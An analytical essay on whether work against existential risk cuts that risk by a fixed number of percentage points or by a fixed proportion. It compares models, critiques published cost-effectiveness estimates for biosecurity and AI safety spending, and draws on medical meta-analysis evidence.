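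An extra month of work prevents catastrophe only if the total work needed, D, is slightly more than would be done anyway, so the month reduces the risk by the probability that D falls in that range. If beliefs about D follow a bell curve, the risk is the area under the curve to the right of the planned effort, and the extra month removes a thin strip of that area. The strip is tallest in the middle of the curve, where the risk is 50%, and about a fifteenth as tall where the risk is 1% or 99%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore expect a much larger reduction from the extra month than someone who puts it at 1%, but someone who puts it at 99% should expect no more than the person at 1%.

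A bell curve assumes a rough idea of the difficulty. The Global Priorities Project is mainly concerned with problems for which nobody knows even the order of magnitude, so that no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than about 30% probability. It suggests spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y. The chance that z units of resources solve the problem is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), so every doubling of resources cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points. If y is ten thousand times x, each doubling removes about 7.5 points, whether the risk is 80% or 20%.

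For still deeper ignorance, the same essay uses a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit on the difficulty. Each doubling of effort then removes the same share of the remaining risk. That share depends on how thick the tail is, and is about 13% with a shape parameter of 0.2. So two reasonable ways to model near-total ignorance about a problem lead to the two rules in dispute, and they differ in whether some finite effort would certainly be enough.

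The essay describes the even spread as a crude approximation and gives cases where it fails. One is a task with a long, predictable part as well as an uncertain one, because luck can't shorten the predictable part. Another is a problem with a slow but reliable solution, which puts a spike of probability at a known amount of work.

Success may also depend on luck. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models an agent who divides effort among approaches of unknown quality. Success arrives at a rate that depends on the effort spent on good approaches and on how hard the problem is. If the agent knew the rate, each unit of effort on a good approach would remove the same share of the remaining chance of failure, which is a proportional cut. But the agent doesn't know the rate, and a failure can mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. A run of failures should therefore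 lower the share the agent expects the next unit of effort on that approach to remove.

### Equal steps in log-odds

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-run future might go, develops what it calls the hidden-difficulty model in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026). In this model, a given effort shifts the log-odds of an outcome by the same amount whatever the starting probability. If p is the probability of the outcome and α measures how much control a unit of effort gives, a small unit of effort changes the probability by α × p(1 − p). The change is greatest when p is 50% and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

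At low risk, 1 − r is close to 1, so the points removed are nearly proportional to r. At high risk, r is close to 1, so the points removed are nearly proportional to the chance of survival, 1 − r. For example, halving the odds of catastrophe takes a risk of 1% to 0.5%, a risk of 50% to 33%, and a risk of 99% to 98%, in the last case almost doubling the chance of survival.

The threshold model leads to the log-odds rule if beliefs about D follow a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly thicker tails, and people disagree only about where its centre lies. Each unit of effort then shifts the log-odds by the same amount. This is a possible reason for the rule to hold, although nobody has shown that beliefs about existential dangers have that shape.

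Uncertainty about the baseline probability, p, lowers the expected effect of an intervention. Forethought gives the example of a campaigner who puts even odds on a bill passing in a city council. The members may be undecided, or they may all be about to follow a mayor who has already decided, though the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying looks more useful in the first case. In the model, the expected effect of a unit of effort is α[m(1 − m) − Var(p)], where m is the average of p. If p is certainly 50%, this gives 0.25α. If p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, it gives 0.0475α, less than a fifth as much.

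The loss is small for milder disagreements. Someone who thinks a 20% risk and a 2% risk are equally likely expects 8% less from a unit of effort than someone certain of 11%. Forethought applies the correction mainly to the chance that a surviving civilisation goes on to flourish, for which its best guess is a reduction of about 60%. It expects a smaller reduction for survival, partly because nuclear near misses are evidence that survival was not guaranteed.

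Forethought notes that the control parameter α varies enormously between problems and can change as work on one problem proceeds. If α depends on p, the formula no longer holds. The model assumes the equal step in log-odds, so it can't show that real safety work has this effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using log-odds for a different purpose in 2022. According to a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he held that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for making advanced AI safe, and that the right goal is to maximise the log-odds of survival. He called this attitude "dying with dignity". The reply doesn't contest the goal, but objects that the phrase is depressing and won't help its author pursue it.

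Yudkowsky proposes a way to score people's contributions, not a prediction of what effort achieves. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% and seven projects each double the odds. The first raises the chance by about one percentage point and the seventh by 17, to 56%. The early projects add few points, but the seventh could not have added so many without them. Scoring by log-odds gives all seven equal credit. A donor who expects no projects after the first should still value it at one point, because expected value depends on the probability of survival, not its log-odds.

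### The rules side by side

Every rule in the table below is set so that the same work cuts a 10% risk to 9%. The figures are the percentage points the work would remove at other baselines under each rule.

| Rule | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional cut | 0.10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Same share off the hazard | 0.10 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Same step in log-odds | 0.11 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
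| Threshold, bell-curve beliefs | 0.15 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| One route closed, other risks differ | impossible | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The last row has no entry at 1% because the route that the work closes carries a risk of 1.1% by itself.

When the baseline risk is below 10%, the proportional, hazard and log-odds rules give almost the same results, and the threshold rule gives similar ones. Someone who is sure the risk is low can use a proportional cut for any of them. The choice that matters at low risk is between these rules and one under which the effect stays the same size as the baseline falls, as in the first and last rows.

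At high baselines, the proportional rule gives a much larger cut than the others. At 90% it removes nine points, more than three times as many as any other rule in the table, and raises the chance of survival from 10% to 19%. At a baseline of 10%, the same work raises that chance from 90% to 91%. A chain of events with one breakable link could produce such a large cut, but every link in a chain that carries a 90% risk is close to certain. A pessimist who puts the risk at 90% and uses the proportional rule by default therefore makes a strong claim about how the catastrophe would happen.

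### How diminishing returns produce proportions

Sittler and Muñoz Morán both defended the proportional cut by appealing to diminishing returns, but neither gave a mechanism. The simplest mechanism is that people take the cheapest precautions first, and each further unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. If the first million dollars halves a risk of 20%, the second takes it from 10% to 5%, and the third from 5% to 2.5%. The third million removes a quarter as many percentage points as the first. Anyone who thinks the risk is low because a lot of work has already gone into reducing it should expect the next million to remove proportionally fewer points.

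Returns can also diminish faster than a proportional rule predicts. Under a Pareto distribution, the risk falls by the same share with each doubling of total effort, and each doubling costs more than the last. Suppose the risk is 20% after the first million dollars and halves with each doubling. The second million removes 10 points. After ten million the risk is 2%, and the next million removes only 0.18 points, whereas a proportional rule would have it halve the risk again and remove a full point. In this example, once earlier spending has made the risk ten times lower, a small additional sum removes a hundred times fewer points per dollar.

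That pattern supports Ord's argument that a high risk has probably been neglected. In the constant-risk model, work is worth more to a pessimist only if doubling the risk more than doubles the percentage points that the work removes. This condition holds if the risk is neglected and returns diminish in this way, because early dollars remove more risk than later ones.

Pessimists who face the same kind of returns to safety work can differ in how much they should expect from more of it. One agrees with the optimist about how much people have already spent but thinks the danger was greater to begin with. For this person, the next dollar removes percentage points in proportion to the risk. Another thinks past work has mostly failed. Suppose this pessimist and the optimist agree that the risk would have been 30% with no safety work and that each unit of effort removes a constant share of the remaining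 risk, but the optimist thinks existing work has brought it down to 2% and the pessimist thinks only to 20%. If total effort now grows by a tenth, the optimist should expect to remove 0.47 percentage points and the pessimist 0.79. The pessimist's baseline is ten times higher, but the gain is less than twice as large. A pessimist who thinks past work achieved nothing should expect nothing from more of the same work.

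Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also rely on diminishing returns when they recommend spending on all three layers of defence, but their recommendation requires returns to diminish faster than they would under constant proportional cuts. If every dollar spent on a layer removed the same share of its remaining probability, the best plan would be to put the whole budget into the layer where that share was largest. Spreading the money is better only when halving the same layer's probability again costs more than the last halving, which they expect once planners have taken the easy measures. They note that a small budget may run out before that happens.

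### Why the baseline is high

The right rule depends on why the baseline is high. Return to the pessimist at 20% and the optimist at 2%, and suppose they agree that a programme would remove 0.2 points if the optimist is right. How many points it would remove if the pessimist is right depends on what they disagree about:

- If the pessimist expects less resilience after a catastrophe that the programme helps to prevent, the answer is 2 points, as in a chain.
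- If the pessimist thinks the targeted danger strikes more often, it is about 1.8 points.
- If the pessimist thinks the problem is harder, and effort shifts the log-odds equally, it is about 1.7 points.
- If the pessimist fears other, independent dangers, or expects the same danger to continue long after the programme ends, it is 0.16 points.

The largest of these figures is twelve times the smallest, although the two people have the same baselines in each case and agree on what the programme does in the optimist's world. Someone who is unsure of the baseline faces the same question, because they may be unsure about the danger that the programme addresses, another danger, or how long the dangers will last.

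Even for a single danger at a single baseline, the size of a cut depends on the cause of the risk. Suppose ten companies are building powerful AI systems, with a 90% chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe. If the ten risks are equal and independent, each is about 21%. A safety method that halves the risk at every company lowers the total to 66%, while one that only a single company adopts lowers it by 1.3 points. If instead all ten systems share one possible flaw, so that either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does, halving the chance of the flaw everywhere lowers the total to 45%. But if only one company fixes its system, the total stays at 90%, because any flaw would remain in the other nine.

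## What published cost-effectiveness estimates and expert surveys assume

A cost-effectiveness estimate for work on existential risk divides the cost of the work by its expected benefit. That benefit depends on the baseline risk, how much the work reduces it, and the value of survival. None of the estimates below uses a reduction observed in a programme at even one level of baseline risk, let alone two.

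The best-known estimate, which Nick Bostrom published in 2013, is not for any particular programme. He assumed that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives and calculated that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million of them. Thorstad reads this as a fixed cut, because the calculation works only if the same number of percentage points is subtracted whatever the baseline risk. The estimate also concerns the risk over humanity's whole future, which the work of one century cannot control.

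The World Bank estimated that raising every country's human and animal health systems to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year for five years. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) budgeted $250 billion for a century of this protection and assumed that it would remove 1% of the risk of extinction by disease.

Muñoz Morán estimates the value of an unspecified action that removes a share of each year's risk. He uses 50% for illustration and calls 0.01% more realistic. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes the cut in risk depends on how much is spent, using a formula whose parameters he chooses.

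| Source | Intervention | Baseline | Kind of cut | Size | Where the size comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | None named | None stated | Fixed | 0.000001 points | Assumed |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Better health systems, $250 billion a century | Extinction by disease, 0.00016% to 2% a century | Proportional | 1% | Assumed, after the World Bank's 20% for pandemics |
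| Muñoz Morán, 2023 | None named | 0.22% a year in his worked example | Proportional | 0.01%, or 50% for illustration | Assumed |
| Jones, 2025 | Spending on AI safety for ten years | 1%, once | Proportional | 33% at the best level of spending | Derived from assumed parameters |

Greaves and MacAskill, in work that Thorstad cites, estimate that early asteroid detection costs fourteen cents per life saved. The choice between fixed and proportional risk reductions matters less for asteroids because astronomers can estimate how often large ones strike. People therefore disagree less about the baseline risk, and anyone who accepts it can convert a proportional reduction into percentage points.

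### Where the 1% for biosecurity comes from

The World Bank expected better health systems to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended that figure to deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They lowered it to 1% for extinction, because a disease capable of killing everyone would probably have been designed to defeat medical countermeasures. This is a good reason to choose a figure well below 20%, but not a reason to choose 1% over 5% or 0.1%.

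They then applied the same 1% to three sets of baselines. The first came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, which gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. For the second, they started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens and assumed that one in 10,000 resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they extrapolated the pattern of past deaths from terrorism and war to attacks that kill more than five billion people. The highest baseline is 12,500 times the lowest.

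A fixed cut could not have worked across that range, because the 0.02 points removed at the highest baseline exceed the entire risk under the second and third methods. The proportional cut therefore reflects this arithmetic and is not evidence that the programme would reduce risk proportionally.

The reason they give for the 1% applies to only part of the range. The 2% baseline is for engineered pandemics, but the 0.05% baseline is for natural ones, which nobody designs to defeat medicine. Suppose better health systems removed the full 20% of the natural risk and 1% of the engineered risk. The cuts would be 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points. The baselines differ by a factor of forty but the cuts by only a factor of two, which is much closer to a fixed cut than to a proportional one. A 20% cut is probably too generous for a natural disease severe enough to end humanity, since the World Bank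 was considering pandemics in general. But the example shows how a proportional rule can fail when deliberate design both raises the risk and reduces the share of it that the same programme removes.

Their conclusion that reducing extinction risk saves years of life more cheaply than ordinary biosecurity would hold even if the 1% were a hundred times too high, provided that their value of survival is right. At their least favourable baseline, reducing extinction risk costs $1,600 per year of life saved, while the cheapest ordinary biosecurity case they consider, against attacks that kill tens of thousands, costs $250,000. They recommend using the figures only to compare orders of magnitude.

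Other conclusions depend on the baseline because the cut is proportional. For policymakers who care mainly about the near term, they also discount future benefits by 5% a year. Their results then imply a cost per life-year of about $26 divided by the chance of extinction by disease this century. They cite $100,000 as the most that rich countries usually think reasonable to pay for a year of healthy life, so the programme meets that limit if the chance is above roughly 0.026%. Of their three sets of baselines, only the survey estimates are that high. If the programme instead removed a fixed number of percentage points, its cost per life-year would be the same at every baseline large enough to allow the full cut.

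### The criticism from background risk

Thorstad objects that the estimate leaves out dangers other than disease. Suppose the total risk is 20% a century and disease accounts for 2 percentage points of it. Removing 1% of the disease risk lowers the total to 19.98%, a cut of one thousandth of the total. With the lowest of the three baselines for disease, the cut is about one part in 12 million of the total.

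The programme removes the same number of percentage points whether or not the other dangers exist, apart from the small overlap between separate routes to catastrophe, but background risk reduces the value of each point. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply the points by 10¹⁶ life-years, which assumes that ten billion people live for a million years and nothing else ends their future. If every century carries a 20% risk, humanity can expect to last only about five more centuries, or 5 × 10¹² life-years, which makes each point worth 2,000 times less.

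Thorstad recalculates the costs twice, first assuming that the programme lowers the risk from disease in every future century, and then that it does so only in this one. The second assumption fits the programme better, because the $250 billion buys one century of protection. The next table gives the cost per life-year under that assumption.

| Source of the baseline for disease | Original estimate | Total risk 20% a century | Total risk 1% a century |
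|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2008 (0.05% to 2%) | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory research (0.00016% to 0.008%) | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Past attacks and wars (0.005% to 0.014%) | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The first row corrects two slips in his version. He copies the lowest survey baseline as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which makes the programme look ten times cheaper at that end, so his figures there are $1,000 and $50. He also gives $13 as the lowest cost when the total risk is 1%, but that would require a 2% risk from disease alone. If disease makes up the whole 1%, the cost is $25. Both slips make the programme look cheaper, so correcting them strengthens his criticism.

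For comparison, he assumes that the best global health charities cost about $100 per life-year. The programme beats that figure only under the higher-risk survey baselines, and only when the total risk is low. Pessimism about other dangers should therefore lower the programme's value by up to a factor of twenty, while pessimism about disease should raise it. If both risks rise in step, so that disease always makes up a tenth of the total, the two effects cancel, as in Ord's original result.

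He adds that the chance of extinction and the length of the future cannot be estimated separately and then multiplied, because riskier futures contain fewer lives. This objection applies to any estimate that varies the baseline risk but holds the value of survival fixed.

Defenders of the estimate reply that the period of high risk may be short. Suppose that the total risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then falls to nearly zero. The chance of catastrophe over the three centuries is 27.1%. If a programme cuts the risk from disease this century from 1% to 0.99%, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, the chance over the three centuries falls by about 0.008 points, to 27.0919%. Background risk reduces the programme's value by 19%, whereas a constant 10% risk would reduce it by 99.9%.

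The arithmetic is correct, and Thorstad accepts in his paper that a time of perils would be one way to keep the value of such work high. He sets the hypothesis aside there because he argues against it elsewhere. Both sides assume that the programme cuts the risk from disease by 1%, but they disagree about how long the danger lasts.

The blog essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives a version of the reply that requires less confidence. It assumes a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring the risk near zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy humanity first. Together, these make reducing existential risk one-hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were assured. The essay argues that this hardly matters when the future might hold 10⁵² people.

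This matters a good deal at the scale Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose, because dividing their 10¹⁶ life-years by a hundred raises the costs in the second row of the table to between $3,100 and $160,000 per life-year, far above the charities' cost. The reply succeeds only if the future holds many more life-years than they assumed. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that the case for the work then depends on a technology that can remove the risk from all other technologies, and argued that such extra assumptions make appealing to the distant future much less attractive to many people, including funders.

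### Safety spending in economic models

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safe. In his model the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

In this model, spending reduces the risk by δ₀ × φ(1 − e^(−αNx)), where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that money could remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α measures how well the spending works. The share removed, φ(1 − e^(−αNx)), does not depend on δ₀, so a given amount of spending removes the same share of the risk at every baseline. This is a proportional cut with diminishing returns and a floor, since some of the risk remains however much people spend.

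In his central case, the initial risk δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable (φ = 0.5), and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This eliminates two thirds of the removable risk, so the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. He values a life at about $10 million, as American agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations.

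Because he counts only people now alive, the value of survival does not depend on the baseline risk, and a pessimist has more reason to spend. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

The table compares Jones's results with those of a fixed version of his formula, in which the same spending removes the same number of percentage points at every baseline. The two versions agree when the baseline is 1%.

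| Risk with no spending | Best spending, proportional cut | Points removed | Best spending, fixed cut | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.11 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 0.80 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 |

His finding that a society should spend more when the risk is higher comes entirely from assuming a proportional cut. With a fixed cut, the best spending doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is the same in every row. The proportional columns also don't measure how the same work performs at different baselines, though a reader could take them that way. The points removed rise sevenfold as the baseline rises fourfold, but only because the society in the bottom row spends almost three times as much as the one in the top row.

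The form also determines when the model's optimal spending is zero, as it is with a baseline risk of 0.1% and everything else unchanged. Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the baseline from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the other uncertain parameters over similar ranges. Optimal spending was zero in a third of the simulations and averaged 8.1% of GDP across all of them. When he raised the upper limit on the baseline to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with zero spending fell to about an eighth.

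These simulations give the baseline risk (δ₀) and the removable share (φ) separate ranges, so a high risk is no harder to remove than a low one. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because the problem is hard would not accept that. The formula for the best spending uses only the product of δ₀ and φ. A pessimist who doubles the baseline to 2% and halves the removable share to a quarter therefore gets the same result as the central case, with 15.8% of GDP spent and 0.33 percentage points of risk removed. The same formula can produce a fixed cut if the removable share shrinks as the baseline grows.

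δ₀ is also hard to choose because it is the risk with no safety spending at all, while people who estimate the danger from AI usually have in mind the world they expect, in which some safety work happens. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the respondents had allowed for a good deal of safety work, their estimates already reflect the cheapest reductions, and more spending would remove less of the remaining risk than the formula predicts for the first dollars.

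An older group of models lets baseline risk change as the economy grows. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reviews two of them, one by Jones and a later one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. In both, a richer society moves effort into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy also brings a larger yearly risk of catastrophe. Faster growth can still be good because society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, which shortens the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell later developed the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

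In a model of this kind, the same low level of risk can occur twice: early, when technology is not yet dangerous and little has been spent on safety, and late, when technology is very dangerous but a rich society has spent a great deal on safety. If safety work has diminishing returns, an extra unit should remove a smaller share of the risk the second time. So even within one model, the baseline risk alone doesn't determine how much the extra work reduces risk.

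The economists choose these functions because they are tractable and behave sensibly at the extremes, with risk never falling below zero. Jones acknowledges this, and varies the parameters widely because nobody has measured them. But he doesn't vary the functional form, which determines how a pessimist's answer differs from an optimist's.

### How much the share matters beside the future

Muñoz Morán's results show that the assumed share can contribute little to a final estimate compared with assumptions about risk and growth. He calculates the value of the 0.01% cut, lasting five years, under twenty combinations of risk and growth. If the risk and the value of each year stay constant, the cut is worth about four hours of the present world. If the risk is temporary and the value of each year grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space, the cut is worth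 about 55,000 years.

The share was the same in both cases, and a tenfold error in it would be small compared with that range, which is a fair reason not to spend much effort refining it. The choice between a share and a number of percentage points still matters, because the error from that choice can grow with the disagreement about the baseline.

He also calls the 0.01% "one basis point", which in finance means a hundredth of a percentage point, but in his formula it is a proportion of the risk. In his worked example the annual risk is about 0.22%, so a cut of a hundredth of a percentage point would be about 450 times as large as the one he calculates.

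Another assumption is how long the effect lasts. He doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and because somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. If a programme makes something happen five years earlier than it would have anyway, it removes a share of five years' risk, not a share of a century's.

### What the experts were asked

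The surveys behind these estimates supply baselines. The 2008 conference participants estimated how likely various disasters were by 2100, and the AI researchers estimated the danger from AI. Clancy takes his baselines from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 170 participants were half specialists and half superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They made forecasts, debated them in groups and revised them, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions that would be settled soonest.

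The two groups still disagreed at the end, when the median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, and the median superforecaster put it at 4%. Clancy converted such forecasts into yearly risks from the new biotechnology, and estimated that the specialists' figure is 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction.

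If a programme removes 1% of the yearly risk of extinction, the specialists should therefore expect it to cut that risk by 140 times as many percentage points as the superforecasters should. No plausible revision of the 1% figure would change the estimate that much.

Where the groups disagree may indicate which rule fits. Their estimates of the risk that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity are within a factor of three, but their estimates of the risk that one kills everybody are far apart. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a chance over several decades and the second is a yearly rate that Clancy derived. Still, it suggests that the groups mostly disagree about the later steps, from a terrible pandemic to extinction. Work that prevents the pandemic acts on an earlier step, about which they nearly agree, so it should remove a similar share of the risk on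 both views. Protecting the last survivors acts on the disputed steps, and the forecasts don't indicate how its effect would differ between the two views.

Clancy mostly calculates how dangerous new biotechnology must be before faster science does more harm than good, rather than guessing what a safety programme would achieve. If he excludes the risk of ending civilisation, the threshold is a rise in yearly mortality of about 0.15 percentage points, well above both groups' forecasts. If he includes that risk, the specialists' forecasts imply, in one version of his model, that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. He also calculates what would follow if better-run science lowered the yearly risk, but he assumes this effect rather than estimating it.

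The forecasts used here cannot be used to test the two rules directly, because they contain only the chance of catastrophe without a named programme. A test would need each respondent to estimate the chance both without the programme and with it. Across respondents, a gap between the two estimates that stays the same as the first estimate rises would show belief in a fixed cut, while a gap that doubles when the first estimate doubles would show belief in a proportional one. Group medians would not be enough, because the comparison needs both estimates from the same person.

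The wording of such a survey could easily decide its result. If asked by what percentage a programme would reduce the risk, many people would probably give a round figure such as 10% whatever baseline risk they assumed, and the question itself would make the data look proportional. Asking separately for the risk with and without the programme avoids this, as well as any confusion between a 10% reduction and a reduction of 10 percentage points.

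Careless answers would create a second bias in the same direction. Suppose everyone believes an intervention cuts risk from 10% to 9%, but some people write 20% for the baseline and still write 9% for the risk after the intervention. They would appear to have a higher baseline and a cut of eleven points. Enough such answers would make a fixed cut look proportional, or even more than proportional. A survey could guard against this by asking for the baseline twice, some weeks apart, then sorting respondents by one answer and calculating the cut from the other.

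Respondents would also need to give the reason for their baseline, because the right rule depends on that reason. Pooling people with different reasons would average several rules together. Even a clear result would measure only what experts believe about a programme's effect, so its usefulness would depend on whether they had seen similar programmes succeed or fail at different levels of risk.

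## Biosecurity: evidence from medical trials and epidemic models

A record of how a programme performed at different levels of risk is stronger evidence than expert opinion about it. Medicine has many such records, because doctors give the same treatment to groups of patients whose chances of illness differ widely. Biosecurity uses some of the same tools, such as vaccines, so these records are more relevant to it than to most other work on reducing existential risk.

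### Four ways to measure one effect

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use an example from trials of drugs for high blood pressure. Among patients at moderate risk, 20% would have a stroke within five years without the drugs and 12% with them. Among patients at mild risk, the figures are 1.5% and 0.9%.

The risk difference is the risk with treatment minus the risk without it. The risk ratio is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, and the odds ratio is the same calculation using odds. The survival ratio compares the chances of avoiding a stroke with and without treatment.

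| Measure | Baseline 20% | Baseline 1.5% | What a constant value would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −8 points | −0.6 points | Fixed cut |
| Risk ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 | Proportional cut |
| Odds ratio | 0.55 | 0.60 | Equal step in log-odds |
| Survival ratio | 1.10 | 1.01 | Same factor on the chance of survival |

The drugs remove 40% of the risk in both groups, so a proportional cut describes them well. A doctor who knew only the result for the riskier patients and assumed a fixed cut would predict that the drugs also take eight points off the other group's 1.5% risk, which is impossible. Assuming a constant odds ratio would cause only a small error, giving a risk of 0.82% after treatment instead of 0.9%.

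The choice of measure also affects decisions. Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which doctors' willingness to treat patients depended on the scale used to describe the benefit.

### Which measure varies least

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of the same treatment. If the trials had different baseline risks, meaning different risks in the untreated group, it can also show whether the effect changed with the baseline. Schmid, Lau and colleagues (1998) tested for such changes in 115 meta-analyses from many areas of medicine in *An empirical study of the effect of the control rate as a predictor of treatment efficacy in meta-analysis of clinical trials*. The risk difference changed significantly with the baseline in 31% of the meta-analyses, the risk ratio in 13% and the odds ratio in 14%.

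Such a test can easily mislead, because the untreated group's risk is used to calculate both the baseline and the effect. If unusually many untreated patients fall ill by chance, the trial shows both a high baseline and a large benefit. Careless survey answers would distort a study of expert beliefs in the same way. Schmid and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this, and found that a simpler regression would have produced about twice as many significant relationships.

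Other studies compare only how much each measure varies between trials, whatever the reason. Engels, Schmid and colleagues (2000), in *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis*, examined 125 meta-analyses and found that risk differences usually varied more than odds ratios. The two measures mostly agreed on whether a treatment worked, and one never showed a significant benefit where the other showed a significant harm. However, the choice of measure does change the predicted benefit for patients unlike those in the trials.

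Deeks's *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002) found that risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent across trials than risk differences in 551 systematic reviews, with no difference between the two ratios. In 114 meta-analyses, he also found that treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome reduced risk by the most percentage points in the trials with the highest baseline risk, as a constant risk ratio predicts.

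*Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison, covering 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The researchers calculated I², the percentage of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. With the most widely used method, I² was zero in 48% of the meta-analyses when effects were measured as risk differences, and in about 56% when they were measured as ratios. I² was more than one percentage point higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in 10% to 15%. Many of the meta-analyses came from the same reviews, so the researchers repeated the comparison with only the largest from each review, 3,125 in all, and found the same pattern.

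Zhao and colleagues present this as supporting evidence, not proof. I² is unreliable when trials are few or the outcome is rare. Critics had also argued that the usual tests reject a constant risk difference more readily than a constant odds ratio, so some of the gap may come from the tests. Even so, every comparison points the same way, and the current Cochrane guidance, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), recommends risk ratios or odds ratios and advises against pooling risk differences without a clear reason to expect them to be consistent.

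If nothing else is known about a treatment, it is thus better to guess that it cuts risk by a fixed proportion than by a fixed amount. This pattern is an average over many treatments, however, and in about one in eight meta-analyses even the proportion of risk removed changed detectably with the baseline risk. The trials also provide little evidence for choosing between a constant risk ratio and a constant odds ratio at low risk, where their predictions are almost the same.

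### Counting the dead or the living

A treatment that lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10% halves deaths and raises the number of survivors by an eighth. Both descriptions are correct, but they imply different effects for patients with other baseline risks. At a baseline risk of 60%, halving deaths would save 30 patients in a hundred, while raising survivors by an eighth would save five. At a baseline risk of 2%, raising survivors by an eighth is impossible, because it would require about 110 survivors per hundred patients.

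In a 1958 paper, the Canadian physician and statistician Mindel Sheps asked whether doctors should count the living or the dead when measuring effects. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, explains her argument using the polio vaccine. If the vaccine never causes polio, the relative fall in cases is the proportion of would-be cases that it prevents. The relative rise in healthy people has no similar interpretation. Smoking acts on people who would otherwise have survived, so the meaningful figure is the proportion of them that it kills. Sheps therefore recommended counting deaths for treatments that help and survivors for exposures that harm.

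Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, work out when the recommended measure stays constant. Their example is penicillin, which prevents rheumatic fever in patients with a bacterial throat infection. Suppose the drug works only against certain strains, and 80% of patients carry one of them. If the drug never causes rheumatic fever, and the susceptible strains are as common among patients who would develop the fever untreated as among those who would not, penicillin prevents 80% of cases. This holds whether the baseline risk is 3% or 0.3%, as long as the strains are equally common in both populations.

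A constant survival ratio for penicillin would need a much stranger mechanism, in which some patients developed rheumatic fever whenever they went without the drug, whatever their immune systems did. Huitfeldt and colleagues think such mechanisms are rare, and suggest an evolutionary reason. Human ancestors were not exposed to penicillin, so a gene that causes an allergy to it did them no harm and could persist. A gene that protected its carriers from every allergy as long as they avoided penicillin would have spread to everyone long ago, so it could not explain why people respond differently today.

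Their argument does not extend to deaths from all causes, because no treatment can rule out every cause of death the way a vaccine can rule out polio. It is plausible that a treatment cuts the risk it acts on by a constant proportion, but much less plausible that it cuts total risk by a constant proportion. The same holds for existential risk whenever a programme acts on only one of its sources.

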